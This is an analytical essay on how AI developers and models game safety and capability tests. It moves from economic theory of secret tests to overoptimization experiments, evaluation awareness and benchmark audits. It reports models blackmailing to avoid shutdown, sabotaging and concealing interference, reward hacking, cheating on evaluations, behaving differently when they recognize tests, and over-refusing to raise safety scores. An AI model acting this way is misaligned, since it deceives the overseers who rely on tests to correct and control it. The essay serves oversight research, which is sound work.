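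Suppose a company has ten weeks to improve its defenses against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Each week of work adds 1.2 points to its cyber score or 1 point to its biological score. If the regulator averages the two scores, ten weeks of cyber work earn 6 points and equal scores earn about 5.5, so the company does only cyber work. If the regulator instead counts one score chosen by coin toss, cyber work alone earns either 12 points or nothing. That still averages 6, but the company can guarantee itself about 5.5 by dividing its time so that the two scores are equal.

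Only a risk-averse company would give up half a point for that certainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme does better than an opaque one if the agent is not risk-averse enough, if it has no private information about which task is easier, or if the payer has little need for balanced effort across the tasks. Even when opacity works, the payer must pay the agent more to bear the extra risk.

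It is doubtful that frontier developers are risk-averse in the required way. A developer about to release its main product may be, but one that has fallen behind its rivals may prefer to gamble. Repeating the test weakens the effect further, because over twenty tests the lucky and unlucky tosses largely cancel out, and the company can earn close to 6 points per test with cyber work alone.

With pass conditions, the regulator also has a simpler solution. It can publish a minimum of 5 points in each area, so that the company has to work on both, whatever its attitude to risk. Ederer and colleagues exclude this option because they consider only pay that rises linearly with each score. Secrecy about the weights is more useful when the regulator can't test every area. Ederer and colleagues find that opacity becomes much more attractive when the payer can use only one measure.

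### A secret test with an easier pass mark

Secrecy can also discourage a developer from submitting an AI model that it privately believes to be unsafe. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) studies this effect in bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates whether a bank would survive a crisis. The bank knows how much a risky investment would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a noisy estimate from its own model. A bank that has seen the regulator's model can work out whether the investment will pass. If it will, the bank invests, even when it knows that the estimate is wrong. A bank that has not seen the model must rely on what it knows about the investment, and because failing the test is costly, this discourages it from making an investment that it knows would do badly in a crisis.

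Suppose an AI developer gains 1 from releasing a model and loses 4 from submitting one that fails. It will submit a model only if it expects at least an 80% chance of passing. With a strict pass mark, very safe models pass 90% of the time, acceptable ones 70% and unsafe ones 20%. With an easier pass mark, the rates are 97%, 85% and 40%. If the developer can run the test itself, it submits exactly the models that pass.

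| Test | Very safe models released | Acceptable models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, strict mark | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Secret, strict mark | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Known, easier mark | 97% | 85% | 40% |
| Secret, easier mark | 97% | 85% | 0% |

The strict secret test stops the unsafe models, but it also deters the developer from releasing acceptable ones. Making the test easier solves this, because the developer still expects its unsafe models to fail too often. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to adjust the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

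They also identify an exception. Disclosure does better than secrecy if banks differ enough and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them. In the example, a developer that loses only 0.5 from a failure will submit any model with at least a one in three chance of passing. The easier mark therefore no longer deters it from submitting unsafe models, which have a 40% chance of passing. The strict mark does deter it, but would also keep the more cautious developer's acceptable models off the market. With only a few developers, a regulator could in principle set a separate mark for each, although a company with a stricter mark than its rival would object.

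Partial disclosure can work better than either full disclosure or full secrecy. The regulator might tell a bank only whether its estimate is well above the pass mark. Banks that don't get this good news become more cautious, but those that do can invest recklessly. In the version published in 2023, Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be best if banks have a large appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do relatively little harm.

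All of this requires the developer to know more than the regulator about how safe its model is. Frontier developers see more of their models than any outsider, but they can still misjudge them. If an unsafe model also looks safe to its developer, the company will expect it to pass as often as an acceptable one, so fear of failure will not deter the company from submitting it. Failing must also hurt the company, which it does not if the company can retry quietly.

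The regulator also needs resolve. In Leitner and Williams's model, the best policy sometimes fails a bank whose investment is probably good for society, because the threat of failing the test keeps banks cautious. A regulator would find it hard to fail one of a handful of AI companies when the product is finished and there is no published rule to cite.

### Criteria that reward improvement

A test doesn't need to be secret when improvement is the easiest way to pass it. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a scoring rule can make this true. The evaluator sees measurable features, such as test results, and the agent chooses among activities that raise them at different rates. If the agent can get better features by shifting effort from the desired activity to another, no scoring rule will induce the desired activity.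 Otherwise some rule can, and a weighted sum of the features is enough.

Suppose a regulator tests an agent on coding and office tasks. A week spent making the agent generally more careful adds two points to each score, while a week of drilling on one kind of task adds three points to that score and nothing to the other. Drilling on coding gains more if the regulator counts only coding (three points to two), but general care gains more if it counts both scores equally (four points to three). Telling the developer the equal-weight rule in full helps, because the developer can then see that general care raises its total more.

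Now suppose drilling becomes more effective and adds five points per week. If the company spends half a week drilling each kind of task, it gains 2.5 points on each score, more than the two points it would gain from general care. No choice of weights can make general care the better option, but adding a third kind of task can, because a week of drilling split three ways adds only about 1.7 points to each score. More varied tests therefore make drilling less attractive even when the company knows every category.

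Including more kinds of task in a test doesn't help against a method that raises every score at once. If the company can add three points to each score in a week by teaching its agent to recognize tests, this will raise scores more than making the agent careful in general, however many kinds of task the regulator includes. The regulator then needs a measure that recognizing tests does not improve, such as the rate of harmful actions in real use.

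The evaluator can choose good weights only if it knows roughly how much each activity raises each score. Teachers have had generations to learn how pupils cram, but a regulator of frontier AI has less experience than the companies it tests. New training methods can also change these effects within months, so a rule that favored improvement for one model may reward drilling for the next. Repeated tests help the regulator notice this, since a large gap between scores on familiar and fresh tasks suggests that the rule rewards drilling too much.

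### Committing to rely on the score less

A regulator that can't prevent gaming can still reduce it by giving the score less influence. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model Goodhart's law and argue that a decision maker should commit in advance to underusing the data.

A simple version shows why. Suppose developers differ in true safety and in their ability to game, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. The regulator estimates a developer's safety by multiplying its score by a weight *w*. The score is true safety plus gaming, and gaming equals the developer's ability times *w*, since a score that matters more is worth more effort to inflate. With all quantities measured from their averages, the mean squared error of the estimate is

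(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

The first term is the error from using too little of the score, and the second is the error from gaming. The total error is 1 if the regulator ignores the score (*w* = 0) or takes it at face value (*w* = 1). A regulator that repeatedly adjusts *w* to suit the latest data will settle at about 0.68, where the error is 0.32. Committing to about 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29, the lowest possible. That is only 9% better than repeated adjustment, so in this example most of the benefit comes from discounting the score at all.

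The commitment is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, developers game less, so their scores are more informative and seem to justify a weight of about 0.74. Frankel and Kartik point out that the decision maker would always want to rely more on the data after receiving them. If developers expect the regulator to raise the weight, they will game more.

Publication can make a promise to limit the use of data believable. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (2024) studies a lender that judges borrowers by their digital profiles, which borrowers can manipulate at a cost. If borrowers can see how much data the lender collects, the lender voluntarily limits collection, because borrowers then manipulate their profiles less. If they cannot, the lender tends to use all the data available. A regulator may therefore have good reason to publish how much a test score counts while keeping the tasks secret.

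Frankel and Kartik's result depends on commitment and on differences in gaming that the regulator cannot see. If every developer inflated its score by the same amount, the regulator could subtract that amount. With a few companies and many tests, the regulator might learn how much each company's scores overstate its safety, but only if later evidence shows how safe its systems were, and rare disasters provide very little such evidence.

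A sharp pass mark is also an extreme way to rely on a score, because a tiny difference near the limit decides whether the model is released. The regulator could reduce the reward for gaming the test by allowing only limited access after a narrow pass and requiring other evidence for wider access.

### What secrecy costs

Companies cannot plan well for a test they do not understand. Leitner and Williams report that banks have long complained that even their best preparations could end in an unexpected and costly failure. They also cite evidence that uncertainty about mortgage rules led banks to lend less. An AI company might similarly hold back a useful model, or spend heavily on precautions that the test does not measure. It would also struggle to tell a fair failure from an arbitrary one. A regulator with a secret criterion can change it after seeing the result, as developers can when they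 write their own conditions.

Secret tests also leak, and repeated testing makes this more likely. Staff move between evaluators and developers, companies keep records of what their models did during tests, and every failure gives a hint about what is being tested. In the example with ten kinds of harm and the $10 million fine, a company that learned which three the regulator would test could pass after spending $6 million, while an honest rival would spend $20 million. The regulator may still believe that its test covers all ten.

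Secrecy also stops the public from checking the regulator. Kupiec objects in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that confidentiality prevents anyone from independently verifying the accuracy of the models behind bank stress tests. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models kept secret could misdirect banking resources at great cost. The Federal Reserve now reveals more about its models than it once did, though not everything. An AI regulator could publish its tasks after each round of testing so that outsiders could look for mistakes, but it would then have to write new tasks for the next round.

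## Experiments: language models trained or selected against a measure

Experiments on language models partly show how fast a real measure loses its value under pressure, which theory does not settle. Researchers optimize a model against one measure, then check it with another that they held out of the optimization.

### The overoptimization curve

Later experiments of this kind follow the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

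They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

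R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, so it grows as optimization changes the model's behavior. The coefficient α reflects how much optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly that benefit diminishes. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

Under best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula gives the gain for any number of answers n. Suppose two proxies both have an α of 1, but β is 0.2 for the better proxy and 0.4 for the worse one.

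| Answers to choose from | True gain, better proxy | True gain, worse proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The gain from selecting with the worse proxy peaks at about 12 answers and is gone by 1,400, when the gain from the better proxy is just reaching its peak. These coefficients are invented, but the shape of the curves is well tested. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they extended the test to 60,000.

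Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Penalizing that distance worked no better than stopping early. The decline in gold score after the peak rules out the benign case, in which the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of the gold score.

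The gold model is itself a reward model, so the curves show how a weak measure departs from a stronger one. They don't show how far either departs from what people want.

### Where a measure's errors lie

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, correcting for longer answers, a well-known exploit, did not remove the decline.

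More comparison data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the two were exactly proportional, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that peak by only 41%. A plain logarithm fits almost as well in several tests, but under exact proportionality the same increase in data would still only double the peak. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted finished answers without training the language model, so it remains open whether training follows the same rule.

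Optimizing a flawed measure does not always make true scores rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so selecting on the proxy does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses deliberately corrupted proxies to show that the damage depends on which answers the proxy scores wrongly. When a proxy scored the best answers wrongly, results looked acceptable under light optimization and collapsed under heavy optimization. When a proxy ranked the top 10% correctly and scored the rest wrongly, results soon came close to the best achievable.

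A test's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a pass condition. A company might find that its test is usually right about ordinary checkpoints, but the checkpoints that matter are the few with the best scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI judges that reason before scoring. These judges beat simpler ones on fixed validation sets, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once researchers trained models against them.

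Correcting a measure during training may not prevent overoptimization. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a proxy that had learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, but training overoptimized it again within 200 steps of every update. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

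Sometimes the proxy improves while the true goal gets much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, trained a model against a flawed reward. The model's answers grew by 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of these examples and from wrong to right on four. Accuracy began to fall early in training, dropping from 50% to 33% on a smaller held-out set between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

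Even a change of prompt can raise a score without improving performance on the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which a new prompt raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started using the expected vocabulary, but it identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Training close to a safety test

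The clearest comparison of a tuned safety measure with an untouched one comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025, its researchers reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train such behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs on a test that covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

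The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of misbehavior on the test only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the model explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. However, training on scenarios like these did not reduce misbehavior on held-out automated audits.

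Another set of training data looked nothing like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model never has to decide what to do itself. Training on this data improved the test result as much as the best earlier set did, using about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader alignment assessment.

If a pass condition had required a rate below 5% on the original test, a model trained on near-copies of the test and a model trained on advice would both have passed, though only the second had improved more widely. A stricter limit would not have separated them, since training on near-copies lowered the rate to 1%. Once a developer has trained a model on situations like those in a test, its behavior rate on that test is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training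 directly against the measure an overseer relies on can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence.

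New tests can also find failures that old ones miss. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered without permission in 5 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13, though both told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would provoke such behavior, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in real use.

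They ran each model only 20 times. By their uncertainty calculation, a model that showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%. Twenty runs are enough to discover a failure, but far too few to certify a low rate.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides good evidence that a measure combining several tests is harder to satisfy with a narrow fix. In the experiments, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures in small open models, one failure at a time. The failures included deception, reward hacking, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received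 a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. They took the geometric mean of these figures, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. The agents knew which benchmarks counted toward the score but never saw the test items. The researchers kept a further benchmark secret from the agents, rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and ran audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

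The gains carried over to the secret benchmark, where the highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the original model. The methods chosen for further testing also did better than the original in nearly all the Petri audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The audits are the stricter check because the researchers had used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods.

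When the agents optimized a single benchmark, almost none of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it optimized, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Three more teams each made progress on a different jailbreak benchmark, but on benchmarks they had not seen, their winning methods changed the average result by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

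This is surprising, because jailbreak tests usually agree. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine safety benchmarks and found that many were barely correlated, but the three jailbreak benchmarks were clearly correlated. Chen and colleagues used different benchmarks, but the contrast suggests that tests can agree on ordinary models and diverge once someone optimizes for one of them. A regulator that saw two tests agree on last year's models might drop one as redundant, and then miss a fix that works only on the remaining test.

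A model can also score well by refusing too much. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the acceptable methods. Chen and colleagues also ran a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, scoring ten kinds of harm together. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but they rejected it for excessive refusals, as they did 69 of the 73 submissions they rejected. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic raised the same concern in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide may do well on a refusal test, but a refusal alone does not make a person in crisis safer.

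Most of the safety benefit seems to have come before the end of the search. In the deception audits, where lower scores are safer, the original model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The lowest-ranked method raised it to 8.1, although it had slightly improved the benchmark score. Prompt injection followed a similar pattern, with most of the improvement in the lower half of the ranking. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they leave open whether the benefit really levels off. If it does, a developer gains very little safety by continuing to raise its benchmark score after audit results stop improving.

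The winning scores are also partly due to luck. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues point out that the 85% figure is the best result from roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upward, and that the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, as a company might retest a model until it passes. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not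 trying hard to avoid detection.

The study covers failures that researchers already know how to measure, and it did not test whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger is greater where research is hard to check, because people and AI agents could overlook the same systematic errors and become confident in a misaligned model.

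### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes tests in general can do well on held-out benchmarks too. Suppose an agent takes harmful actions in 0.02% of the tasks it recognizes as tests and in 0.5% of all others. If it recognizes 60% of the test tasks, its measured rate is about 0.21%, which is above a limit of 0.1%, so it fails. If further training raises recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to about 0.07% and the agent passes. It still takes harmful actions in 0.5% of tasks in real use if it mistakes none of them for tests.

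To find out whether recognition explains a fall in the measured rate, evaluators could track the rate separately for tasks the model recognizes as tests and tasks it doesn't. In this example, neither rate has changed. But evaluators would need thousands of runs to measure such low rates, and a reliable way to tell when the model has recognized a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell safety tests from real use, using transcripts of both, and reports two sources of bias in earlier work. Changing the model that produced the real-use transcripts can change which models appear most aware. A prompt that brings out the ability in one model can leave another near chance, so a low awareness score may only reflect a poor choice of prompt.

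A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, and can do either without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that some reports measure what a model represents internally and others what it says or does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes recent findings on how these are connected. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Lynch and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are weakly consistent with this. The model covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not.

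That is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In their larger searches, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model show more awareness of testing, but they judged this from its conversations, so they could have missed silent recognition. Examining the model's internal activations may help. Hua and colleagues (2025), whose work the same summary describes, trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator can do this only if the developer grants access to the model's internals.

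*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. A pass condition should treat this as missing evidence. Otherwise, a low rate of misbehavior would count in the model's favor when it is least informative.

### Experiments without a launch date

None of these experiments shows how a company behaves under commercial pressure. The researchers decided in advance what to optimize, held out a second measure, and published the results when the two diverged. A company preparing a release has to pay for the second measure itself, and a bad result could delay the product. The company may never build such a measure, or may start training against it as soon as the results are bad. Outsiders often couldn't tell because, as Kumari notes, much of the testing still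 takes place inside the companies.

The experiments also don't measure how often such failures would occur in practice. Kutasov and colleagues show that training on near-copies of a test can produce a very good score with little improvement elsewhere, and that Anthropic's own audits could detect this. Their results cannot show how often a developer with a finished model and a nearly passing score would train on near-copies, or whether it would hold back the release after seeing the audits.

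## How frontier developers have treated benchmarks and their own release conditions

Commercial pressure is easiest to observe on capability benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks companies use to compare their models. A high score helps sell a model, and outsiders can sometimes find out how the company got it. The record on release conditions is shorter, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

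Companies have an incentive to make their models look capable on benchmarks. Under a safety policy that incentive can reverse, because a model that appears to have a dangerous capability may need expensive safeguards before release. How companies have treated benchmarks is therefore good evidence that they respond to measures, but weaker evidence of how they treat tests where a low score benefits them.

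### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4.

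Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck contributes to the best of several scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

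Meta's versions presumably differed, which would increase the gain. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in what voters like. They also simulated testing more versions, but the two results they report, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from twenty, are hard to reconcile. Their live tests are more convincing, although they cover only two pairs of models. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so Meta's actual gain is unknown.

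A company can also train on the prompts that visitors give its private versions. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. A company with many private versions could therefore benefit from two of the four routes, the choice of model and the training method.

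Several of these researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They acknowledge that a developer normally finishes training with several candidates and has to choose one. But when a company publishes only the top score, part of its lead comes from gaming, even if the site allows this and everyone acts in good faith. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

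### Two coding tests and their audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from bug reports in open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

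They found serious flaws in about 82 of these problems (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. If nobody could solve the flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes that described the missing detail.

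OpenAI then had another model question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, each model reproduced the official fix or the problem's exact wording, so all three had seen some of the material during training. OpenAI gives an innocent explanation, which is that the problems come from public code that many developers use as training data. Even unplanned exposure to the answers inflates a score.

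OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI describes auditing this benchmark too and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks were easy to pass because their tests did not check the whole fix. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

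These errors matter for release decisions because OpenAI uses capability scores under its Preparedness Framework and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Tests that reject correct fixes lower a model's score, while leaked answers and lax tests raise it. A company competing for customers has good reason to search for wrongly rejected fixes, but if it needed to show that a model was below a dangerous threshold, it would have more reason to search for leaked answers. An audit can therefore improve a benchmark and still select evidence in the company's favor. The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified, for example, looked only at problems that a model often failed, so they would have missed tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

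### Three results from one test

How evaluators count cheating can matter more than any of these flaws. In June, METR (2026), which tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

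| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Under a pass condition that required a time horizon below 50 hours, the same model with the same answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, would pass if cheating counted as failure and fail under either of the other rules. The right rule depends on the risk. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the concern is that the model could replace human researchers, because it hasn't shown that it can do a task it cheated on. When the concern is that the model could break out of its restrictions, finding the exploit should count against it, because breaking out would take the same skill.

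The wording of the criterion could be gamed here, but METR left little room for that because it already had a standard method and published the other results as well. It considered none of the three figures robust. METR concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, and cautions that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

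METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehavior was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model could have learned to evade detection. A pass condition that only limited detected cheating would reward learning to evade detection as well as real improvement. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents again focused much of their effort on how the test scored them.

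### An older benchmark that kept its ranking

Heavy use does not always ruin a benchmark. Researchers spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the classifiers ranked in almost the same order.

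Later classifiers tended to lose slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting their classifiers to the old images, the later classifiers should have lost the most, because they followed more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images were a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest new images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

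This supports using a benchmark to choose the better of two models, but it is less reassuring for a pass condition with a fixed threshold. One of the best classifiers scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones, so a rule requiring 80% would have passed it on one test and failed it on the other without anyone needing to game the test. A lower score on a fresh test is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless the evaluator knows that the two tests are equally hard or can compare many models on both.

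ImageNet is a better guide to repeated tuning than to the other problems with testing language models, because an image classifier could not recall a published solution to a test item or tamper with the program that graded it.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind. The policy listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with each capability would need. It grouped the safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

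These conditions led to some real safety work. Anthropic (2026) says it built filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons in order to comply with ASL-3, which it first applied to models in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but blocking dangerous requests is a more direct safety measure than raising a test score.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger security, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, but no longer promises to do so alone.

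Anthropic also replaced a threshold for models that do AI research. Under the old policy, the next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to writing an affirmative case, though it recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" when a model reaches the new threshold.

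Anthropic gives three reasons for the revision: the capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. It says it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy, so it openly dropped the commitment instead.

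The removal of the pause best fits honest revision, because Anthropic announced and explained the change and did not claim to have met the old condition. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that breaking commitments officially now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later, and especially more than changing the policy quietly just before a release. Anthropic's reasons are still open to dispute. It argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but almost any developer could give the same reason for dropping almost any burdensome condition.

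The new research threshold is harder to classify. Anthropic says that some models had clearly approached the policy's thresholds, though it doesn't identify all of them, so it already had some of the relevant results when it made the revision. The more demanding definition also makes the condition apply later. An outsider would need to know how Anthropic's current models compare with the old and new thresholds. Without that comparison, honest revision is plausible but less certain than it is for the pause.

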